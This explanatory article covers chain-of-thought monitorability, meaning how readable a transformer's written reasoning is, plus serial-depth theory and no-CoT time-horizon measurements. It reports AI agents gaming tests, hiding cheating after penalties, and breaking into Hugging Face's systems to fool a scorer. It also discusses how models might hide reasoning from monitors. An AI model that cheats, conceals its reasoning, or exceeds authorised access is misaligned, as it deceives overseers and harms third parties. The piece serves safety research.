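# Recurrent architectures, transformers and the readability of AI chain of thought

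## What is a chain of thought, and why can people read it?

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a language model writes for itself while working towards an answer. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one small piece at a time. Since about 2024, developers have trained the strongest of them, known as reasoning models, to write at length before answering, so that they can try an approach, check it, drop it and try another. Users often see only the answer or a summary, but the developer can keep the full text, and people or other AI systems can check it for signs of error, cheating or unauthorised plans.

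Researchers first used the chain of thought because it made models better at hard problems. Its readability is largely a by-product of how the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, generates text and of the human writing developers train it on. Newer designs let a network carry out more steps internally before it writes anything, and researchers disagree about how much readable reasoning would remain if developers adopted them.

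### From one token to the next

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. Given the input "17 × 24 =", the network first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of several thousand numbers learned in training. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Between the embedding and the output, the lists are called hidden states, and the network computes with these numbers rather than with words.

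Each layer does two things at every position in the text. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result. For attention, the layer computes a query vector q from the hidden state at the current position, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from the hidden state at each position i up to and including that one. It then weights each position by

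wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the length of the key vectors, and adds up the values in those proportions, Σ wᵢvᵢ. The closer the match between query and key, the more of that position's information flows in. In the example, the position of the equals sign can draw on the positions that hold 17 and 24.

After the last layer, the network turns the last position's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling routine picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. Each run through the network is called a forward pass and yields one new token. The software adds that token to the text and starts the next pass.

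A transformer carries two kinds of information from one pass to the next. It keeps the keys and values of earlier positions in memory, so each layer can use earlier hidden states from its own level of the stack. It also feeds the chosen token back in as input at the bottom. A result computed near the top can reach the early layers only through the chosen token.

A short problem shows what this does for reasoning. A school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and hands out 39 pencils; how many are left? A model that answers at once has to get from the question to the first digits of "369" in a single pass. A model that writes a chain of thought might produce "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408. 408 − 39 = 369." By the time it reaches the addition, 340 and 68 are part of its input, exactly as if the user had typed them, and the pass that produces 408 has only to add two numbers that are already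 there. Change the 340 to 350 before the model goes on, and a model that relies on its written steps will arrive at 379. (A large model may well manage a sum this small without writing. The mechanism matters more when the steps run into the hundreds.)

### Why the steps come out in human language

The intermediate tokens could in principle be any code that later passes can use. They come out in a human language, such as English or Chinese, because of pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing. That writing includes worked solutions, proofs and forum posts in which people think aloud. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several rival laboratories, calls the result a "natural language prior", meaning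 that models tend to use the chain of thought much as people use language.

Before reasoning models, users got chatbots to write out a chain of thought by asking them to think step by step. Developers now train models to do it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the common recipe as fine-tuning on long examples of written reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, the program scores the final answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of successful attempts more likely. The program doesn't score the chain of thought itself, so the algorithm favours it only to the extent that it led to a good answer.

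Developers train a model's answers to look helpful and harmless, which rewards a model that cheats for giving answers that hide the cheating. The chain of thought is useful to read because it isn't under this pressure, as long as developers leave it out of the scoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares it to private thought, which nobody punishes.

The same freedom means that nothing in the reward keeps the prose readable. Korbak and colleagues warned that heavy reinforcement learning could make the text drift from legible English, as it had in earlier experiments with smaller models. OpenAI checked two of its own large training runs in 2025 and found no material loss in how well a monitor could use the text, though it noted that these were only two data points. The excerpts that OpenAI released the following summer are terse. In one, published in *The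 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." A patient reader can follow that, but it doesn't read like ordinary prose.

### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

People who call a chain of thought "readable" may mean any of three things.

A chain of thought is legible if a reader can understand it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning, presumably because outsiders would have struggled with the original alone. They propose that developers publish a legibility score for each model, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow).

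A chain of thought is faithful if it reports the reasoning that produced the answer, which even perfectly clear text may not do. In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and, where a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The test may be too strict. Exame also reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

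Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing or will do. Under OpenAI's definition, it depends on both the reader and the model. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes the best-known example, an OpenAI experiment in which an older model, GPT-4o, read a newer model's reasoning during training on coding tasks. GPT-4o found passages such as "Let's hack" where the newer model went on to game the tests. When the researchers penalised such passages, the newer model stopped writing them but kept cheating.

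Success on one of these counts does not guarantee success on another. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three open-weight models analyse computer code for security flaws. In one model, they found some evidence, though not strong, that an internal signal tied to the stated reasoning affected the verdict. They then gave a jury of OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and asked it to grade each analysis. Even with the reference answers, the jury missed plausible but wrong reasoning, marking only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect.

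Extra text can even make a monitor worse. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Exame reports, a monitoring model missed 19 per cent of another model's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI published the comparison without giving the number of cases or explaining the difference, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. In almost every setting of OpenAI's broader 2025 study, however, which used 24 test environments, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers.

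### What the text was good for in July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that act through software tools, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Logs of their actions could show much of what had happened, but it was harder to establish why the agents had done it.

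OpenAI let three outside investigators onto its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that roughly 1,200 agents had been in contact and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents' most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers to their test. Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of the investigation, says that this finding came from analysing the agents' reasons in their chains of thought.

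The transcripts also show that some agents had recognised the problem. "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," one wrote, before another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI's own retrospective review of the reasoning, actions and outputs found that complex cheating had already been increasing during a training run that fed into the main model involved. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the chains of thought had been one of the only ways to piece the events together (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

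The evidence has gaps. The transcripts were so long that the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the activity. METR also marked places in its paraphrases where it was unsure what the agent had meant. All of this reading took place after the activity. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its CoT monitoring would probably have caught the activity had it been running at the time.

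### Why expect the reasoning to be there at all?

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning should show up in its text, and the difference between them is important later.

One reason is necessity. A transformer cannot solve a hard enough task without writing down intermediate results, because the text serves as its working memory. The paper considers it likely that the gravest kinds of misbehaviour need long planning. If so, some of that planning has to pass through the text. The paper acknowledges that this argument has limits. Some dangerous acts may take little reasoning. A model could also write down the harmless part of a plan and keep the incriminating part in its hidden states, or come to use words in ways that no reader can decode.

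The other reason is propensity: models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, because training has left them with the habit. This is useful to a monitor but offers less assurance, since further training can change the habit. In a talk titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) said that models struggle to suppress information in their reasoning even when instructed to. But *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought.

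The Hugging Face transcripts probably contain both reasoning the agents needed to write down and reasoning they wrote out of habit. The agents worked for days on a long technical problem and could hardly have kept all their reasoning in their hidden states. But an agent can take an unauthorised action without writing that it is unauthorised, so remarks of that kind, which are the most useful to an investigator, look more like habit.

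A change of architecture could first reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning. Recurrence feeds a network's internal state back into the same weights for further processing, and each round adds steps to the computation without adding words to the text. Looped transformers, which run some of their layers several times before producing each token, are one form of recurrence. Kahn reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used this technique in part of its GPT-6 Astra model.

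A recurrent model might still write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, and a monitor might still catch problems in it. But a transcript that shows nothing wrong would be weaker evidence that the model's plan is harmless, because the model could have planned without writing the plan down. How much weaker depends on the design's serial depth, which is the number of sequential steps it can take between written tokens.

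## Why must a transformer write down long reasoning?

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces the next token. Many problems fit within that limit because their parts can be computed in parallel. In others, each step depends on the result of the one before. When such a problem is long enough, the model has to write down some intermediate results. Korbak and colleagues made this necessity argument for reading the chain of thought.

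For example, suppose a prompt lists a thousand numbered lockers and gives the number written on the slip inside each one. Locker 17 holds the number 402, locker 402 holds 88, and locker 88 holds 951. The task is to start at locker 17 and follow the slips 300 times. Attention is well suited to a single lookup. The query encodes the locker's number, the matching key belongs to that locker's entry, and the value contains the number on its slip. But the network can't form the query for the third locker until it has the number from the second.

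### Up through the layers, back through the text

Within the network, information only moves up through the layers. Attention can carry it from an earlier position in the text to a later one, but each such move also goes up a layer. In a 60-layer model, a piece of information can therefore pass through at most 60 layers, however long the text is.

The stored keys and values don't change this, because layer 10 gets only what layer 9 computed at earlier positions. Only a written token can carry a late layer's result back to the first layer, where all 60 layers can work on it again. But one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 entries carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 8,192 16-bit numbers takes up 131,072 bits.

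The remaining premise is that some tasks need more dependent steps than the layers can provide in one pass, and that rearranging the steps can't remove the dependence. If a model can follow 30 slips in one pass, following 300 takes at least ten passes, and the model has to write down the number it has reached at the end of each pass.

It is harder to say how many slips a pass can follow, because one layer doesn't correspond to one step. The first layers could work out where two slips lead from every locker at once. The next could use those results to find where four lead, then eight. The number of slips the network can follow would double every layer or so, but this would require much more work in parallel.

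He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured this reach in small transformers on a similar puzzle, in which the model is given a list of rotations of a solid and must find which of 60 possible rotations has the same effect as the whole list. During training, they showed the models the running result at every position so that a lack of guidance wouldn't hold them back. Without a written chain, two-layer models kept track of about 8 rotations, four-layer models about 30 and eight-layer models about 110. These figures stayed roughly the same regardless of the list's length.

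Models that wrote down the running result after each rotation solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. The researchers then let such models finish their chains, replaced the chains with filler and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing.

### What the theorems establish

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they need, makes the argument more rigorous. One of its standard models is the circuit, a network of simple logic gates with no loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which determines how long the circuit takes to run if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready. One pass through a transformer corresponds to a shallow circuit, and a longer prompt makes that circuit wider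 but not deeper.

More exactly, a transformer can compute in one pass only what falls within a class called TC⁰, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, meaning that their size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can count, but they probably can't simulate every finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. The rotation puzzle is such a machine, with 60 states.

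How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out the main cases in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory of about log n |
| About n | Among others, everything a finite-state machine can do |
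| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10. Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't identify a concrete reasoning problem on which a chain that short would help. Clear gains begin when the chain is about as long as the input. Chains of polynomial length, in the last row, cover a huge range of problems, but a length of n³ would mean a billion passes for the same 1,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal consider polynomial-length chains probably impractical for a large model.

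In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that for any circuit with T gates, they can build a transformer that reproduces it by writing T tokens. Each token records the output of one gate. To produce the next token, attention fetches the next gate's two inputs from the original input or from earlier tokens, and the small network in the layer combines them. Each pass does only one gate's work, however deep the circuit is. In their words, writing the token back "resets the 'depth'" of the intermediate result to 0.

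A very short chain adds little because a wide, shallow circuit can try every possible version of it at once and keep the one that is consistent with itself. If each token is a 0 or a 1, a chain of ten tokens has only 1,024 possible versions, but trying every version of a 1,000-token chain would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ branches.

Their experiments fit the theory. They trained small transformers to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent in most settings, no better than guessing among five answers. With a chain, the models solved the task. To test whether the chains helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained other models with the same partial results as targets but made them answer immediately. Those models did worse than models with a chain on all three serial tasks in the study, especially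 when they had few layers. Even shallow models could do well without a chain at adding numbers modulo 7, a task that splits easily into parallel parts.

The theorems describe what happens as the input grows without end, so they don't give the length at which a particular 60-layer model will fail. Most of them also depend on unproved conjectures, chiefly that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits may become slowly deeper as the input grows. Most specialists believe this, but if it is false, a shallow network might be able to imitate any finite-state machine. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealised transformer, in which each attention head divides its weight equally among some positions and ignores the rest.

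A few results don't depend on unproven conjectures. Li and colleagues show that if the numbers in the network have a fixed precision, one pass falls within AC⁰, a smaller class that lacks majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones, but a transformer can if it writes down intermediate steps. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that a transformer with L layers can apply L functions in sequence only if the size of its hidden states grows as a power of the input length. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier.

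These unconditional bounds may still be far from limiting models in practice. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) deals with the smallest case, two lookups in a row in a single layer. If the tables have n entries, the layer must fail when H(d + 1)p is less than n log n, where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of the hidden state and p the number of bits per number. With 64 heads, a hidden state of 8,192 and 16-bit numbers, H(d + 1)p is about 8.4 million. Even for this single layer, the tables would need roughly 450,000 entries each before the theorem applied.

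### Counting the steps

The theorems give no figure for a real model, so Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah at Google DeepMind proposed a way to calculate one in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (March 2026). They defined opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that passes through no interpretable step, such as a written token.

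Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the whole network down into elementary operations and count each as one step. An operation either combines two numbers, by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger or smaller, or applies a reasonably smooth function to a single number. Counting layers would be simpler, but developers disagree about what a layer is. Some might count normalisation, which rescales the hidden state, as a layer of its own. An attention layer also involves a longer sequence of operations than a plain multiplication by weights.

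The depth of a network f is then

Depth(f) = min over circuits C computing f of (the length of the longest path in C),

where the number of gates in C may grow only polynomially with the number of weights in f. Without this restriction, a giant table that listed the right output for every possible input would make any network look shallow. To get the opaque serial depth, the analyst marks the points in the computation that people can read, calculates the depth of each stretch between them, and takes the largest.

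They work through an example network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, for a depth of 1 + 1 = 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, all at once, which takes one step. Adding the four products takes two steps: two pairs first, then the two sums. ReLU takes one more. The depth is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
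- The output multiplies four numbers and adds the products, for a depth of 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs many more than nine operations, but most of them happen in parallel.

Adding numbers in pairs also explains why depth rises so slowly with size. A sum of k numbers takes log₂ k steps, rounded up, so a million numbers take 20 steps. Doubling the size of the hidden state or the length of the text adds one step to each sum over it, while doubling the number of layers nearly doubles the total depth.

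Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, whose weights anyone can download, assuming the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length affects depth even less. For the 1B model, the depth is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens, so the last doubling, from 16,384 tokens to 32,768, adds 8 steps. The coefficient is small partly because 22 of the model's 26 layers attend only to a window of 512 tokens.

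The same researchers wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds, while a careful hand calculation can take hours. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than those calculated by hand, mainly because it misses places where a circuit could combine two operations. They also ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It uses 8 of the 64 networks in each layer, and about 11 billion of its 91 billion weights, for each token. The program gave a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and the researchers concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than ordinary ones.

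The idea makes sense, because experts run in parallel and add weights without adding steps, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and the researchers ran its calculation for 512 tokens of text instead of 128,000. Per layer, the gap shrinks from 2.8 times to 1.6 times, and part of the remaining gap comes from the shorter text and a smaller hidden state.

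### Which outputs count as readable

The figures above treat every token as readable. If the tokens of the chain of thought didn't count as readable, an opaque path could run through all of them, and the depth would be thousands of times greater. This happens in designs that feed back a hidden state in place of a token. So the result depends heavily on which points the analyst marks as readable.

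Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the analyst but suggest two kinds of evidence. Researchers can test whether a reader who sees only the marked points can answer questions about the model's reasoning. They can also look at how training shaped the output, which should be more readable the more it was trained to imitate human writing rather than to meet another goal, such as solving problems.

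Redwood Research turned the evidence about training into a fixed rule. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call their version NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. Redwood Research first published it on its blog on 10 September 2026. An output counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
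- The model uses only tokens that got their meaning from pretraining, apart from a few markers with a clear function. Invented tokens, blends of several tokens and raw hidden states don't qualify.
- Developers haven't altered the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data. This excludes, for example, a system that packs its hidden states into blocks of text and unpacks them again at the next step.
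- Training doesn't adjust the tokens as if they were continuous numbers. In ordinary models, the sampling step prevents that, because the choice of a token is all or nothing and the training algorithm can't send small corrections back through it.

An analyst can check all of these from the design and the training plan, before anyone has trained the model. The rule was meant to allow this so that developers could use the figure when deciding what to build. The drawback is that NLS depth doesn't reflect how readable the text turns out to be. If reinforcement learning makes a chain of thought unintelligible, the tokens still count as readable and the depth stays the same.

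Under this rule, an ordinary transformer's depth over a whole task equals its depth in one pass at the maximum text length, even if the model writes for days. Saving text notes for later or exchanging text messages with other agents does not add depth either, because both pass through readable tokens.

Sheffield and colleagues also changed the elementary operations. Their circuits may use any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, up to a limit of 10²⁶ gates. With such gates, two 16-bit numbers fit into one value, one step can both multiply and add, and normalisation can run alongside other work. With these changes, the Redwood calculation has 73 steps in most layers of Gemma 3 1B, while the Google DeepMind calculation has 169, 68 of them for the main normalisations. For the whole model, Redwood's bound is 1,954 and Google DeepMind's is 4,490. Both bounds are for the same model,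 so figures calculated under different rules can't show which of two models is deeper.

For a standard transformer with L layers, a hidden state of size d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give a rough formula:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from sums over the hidden state, which the first term in the brackets covers. The second comes from attention's sum over the text, and the 17 covers smaller operations. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the detailed result.

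A larger model might have 60 layers and a hidden state of 8,192, and process a text of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, for a total of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the text length would raise the total to 5,220, doubling the hidden state to 5,400, and doubling the number of layers to 10,320.

Developers have mostly not made their models much deeper. Among open-weight models, Sheffield and colleagues found that NLS depth rises roughly in proportion to N^0.26, where N is the number of weights a model uses for each token. Ten times as many active weights thus go with about 1.8 times the depth. They then estimated the growth over time:

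1. Under a well-known scaling rule, the best number of active weights grows with the square root of the computing power used in training, so depth should grow with about its eighth root.
2. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models has grown fivefold a year.
3. The eighth root of 5 is about 1.22, so depth would grow by 22 per cent a year and double every three to four years.

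No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and it would be surprising if any closed model had more than twice that. But models now write far more text before they answer than they used to. Developers have added serial computation mainly by having models write more text, which a monitor can read.

### How much the argument can bear

These depths are upper bounds, because an analyst finds one by describing any circuit that computes the same function as the network, and nobody knows how to find the shallowest. The true depth may be well below the published figure, so a high figure doesn't prove that the network does much hidden reasoning, though a low one is still reassuring.

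In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, for example, each of the 61 layers runs two normalisation routines of 100 steps each, which add 12,200 steps of NLS depth in total. Yet each routine handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. When they ignored those routines, the deepest remaining path was 25 per cent shorter. They take the above-average depth of Kimi-K3 more seriously, because its extra steps come from an unusual kind of attention with learned weights.

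Even if we knew the exact depth, we couldn't convert it into an amount of reasoning. The 5,160 steps in the example are operations such as additions and multiplications, and it may take hundreds of them to do anything a person would recognise as a step of thought. But doubling tricks like the one with the lockers can fit many apparent steps into a few layers. Experiments are needed to find out how much models can do without writing.

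Such experiments can't fully substitute for the theory, because a model may need its chain of thought for reasons other than depth. He and colleagues gave the rotation puzzle, in words, to open-weight Qwen3 models. With its full chain of thought, the largest solved 62 per cent of lists with four rotations and 29 per cent of lists with eight. Without a chain, or with filler in its place, no model solved more than 3 per cent. Depth can't explain why the Qwen models failed at four rotations, because the largest has dozens of layers and tiny four-layer networks had tracked about 30 rotations after being trained to do so. More likely, nobody had trained the Qwen models to track rotations in their hidden states.

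The small networks had a similar problem. On one variant of the puzzle, a shallow circuit could in theory have reached full accuracy, but models without a chain reached only 25 per cent because training never found the circuit. Better training could remove this need for a chain without changing the architecture, but it could not overcome a limit set by the model's depth.

Serial depth also doesn't measure parallel work. A single pass over a long text involves a vast amount of unreadable computation at thousands of positions, yet its serial depth can be low. A model could use that computation to weigh many options at once. Sheffield and colleagues reply that a dangerous project, such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, eventually requires settling on a strategy and improving it in stages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues support this with a theorem that, under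 widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve some general planning problems. But the theorem concerns the worst cases, and a particular harmful plan may be easy to work out.

Deciding what counts as "interpretable" involves a lot of judgement. Text diffusion models, for example, draft a whole passage at once and revise it over many rounds. Their intermediate drafts consist of ordinary words, so both measures treat some of these models as shallow. But if one draft reads "The answer is 8" and the next reads "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the answer changed but not why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this example to distinguish the content of a step, which the reader can understand, from the reasoning behind it.

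Even for ordinary transformers, the argument shows only that some information has to pass through the text, not that it has to be in plain words. A model following the lockers could write "blue" for 402 as long as later passes decoded it correctly. He and colleagues point out that none of their theorems requires the chain to be faithful or readable. A model could also write two readable statements but spread the long calculation connecting them over other tokens, in a form no reader recognises. A monitor that makes one pass over the text can't then confirm that the second statement follows from the first without redoing the calculation.

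Brown-Cohen and colleagues are fairly optimistic about current models. They cite tests in which models that needed a chain of thought to do a task struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor and still do the task well. But they note that a transformer can, in principle, carry out hidden computation in text that looks completely normal, and they expect that a developer who trained a model to do this would eventually succeed.

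## How much reasoning do ordinary transformers already leave unwritten?

The depth of a network limits how many unwritten steps it can take, but we need experiments to measure how much useful work a model does within that limit. For the leading models of spring 2026, the best estimate is about three minutes of human work, meaning that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeds about half the time on questions that take a person that long, without writing any reasoning. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, GPT-5.5 is an ordinary transformer, and the figure had been rising for years before anyone reported recurrence in a leading model.

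In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. As a test, he proposed asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. The model has to recall 92 and 76 and add them before it writes anything. Redwood Research later found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in 128 of 128 attempts. Two older models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, also got it right every time if the prompt included ten sample questions with answers or repeated the question five times. Repeating the question gives the network more positions at which to work in parallel, though it adds no layers.

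### Timing the unwritten work

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, reports a much broader test of 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate without writing any reasoning. The 43 benchmarks, or sets of test questions, cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, software tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in innocent-looking text. Instructions and limits on the output format kept the models from reasoning in text before they answered.

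The researchers rated each question's difficulty in two ways. The first measure was the average time a person needs with a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. They already had human times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The second was the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, used in a successful attempt, out of eight tries. They dropped the questions that o3-mini never solved.

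For each model, they then fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from likely success on quick tasks to likely failure on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b log t)),

where t is the human time and b is negative. The horizon is the value of t at which P is one half. There a + b log t = 0, so log t = −a/b. If b is close to zero, the curve is nearly flat, and a slight change in the data can move the horizon a long way.

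GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. The model may take fewer than 1,500 steps in its hidden states, because reasoning models' text often contains checks and restatements, and GPT-5.5 may recall something that o3-mini had to work out.

Since 2019 the horizon has doubled about every 373 days (95 per cent interval 167 to 691). Measured in o3-mini tokens, it has doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). An earlier study of software tasks, which let models write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days, about half the 373-day figure. The two trends diverged after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues say this is because most gains since then have come from written reasoning, which is good news for anyone who wants to monitor it.

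If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. With a doubling time at the slow end of the interval, it would still reach almost 10 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to work out a long-term plan for gaining power. Twenty-five minutes would allow much more reasoning. An agent can also do this much unwritten reasoning again at every action, although it can bring a conclusion back to its first layers only by writing something down.

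### How firm is the figure?

The horizon estimate for any single model is imprecise, and GPT-5.5's 95 per cent interval runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The trend is steadier because it draws on many models. It changes little when the researchers drop any one of them, and separate fits for different subjects gave doubling times between 246 and 387 days. When they kept only questions with measured human times, the estimated doubling time was 349 days, but the interval widened to between 166 and 1,883 days, or about six months to five years.

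The short-answer benchmarks behind the main trend also contain few questions that take a person more than half an hour. Nearly all of these come from a single family of tests, in which the model has to spot sabotage in another agent's work. Adding longer tasks barely changed the trend, but some of those tasks let a model write code or call tools repeatedly, and it can do some of its reasoning in the code and tool calls.

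Some errors probably make the estimated horizon too short. A model trained to reason in writing may do badly when testers suddenly forbid it, and a better prompt could elicit more unwritten reasoning. The estimate also leaves out reasoning that a model might encode in harmless-looking text. Memorised facts, however, make it too long, since some benchmarks include questions that need recall more than reasoning.

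The average hides large differences between tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives results for Astra on 37 of the benchmarks, from a run in September 2026, next to those for GPT-5.5. These are the percentages of correct answers on some of them:

| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 100 |
| School mathematics in words (GSM1k) | 84 | 97 |
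| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Chained lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 |

The lookups resemble the locker puzzle, with chains of up to ten. GPT-5.5 failed more than a third of them, although a network that large should have more than enough depth for ten lookups. As with the Qwen models and the rotation puzzle, the limit probably comes from what the model has learned in training to do in its hidden states.

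Astra's horizon is harder to estimate. It scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the benchmarks, which left the fitted curve almost flat. The short-answer questions gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit to the interval. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. When they instead left out the benchmarks that Astra had mastered, they got 9 minutes. They settled on a range of 8 minutes to an hour and a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone.

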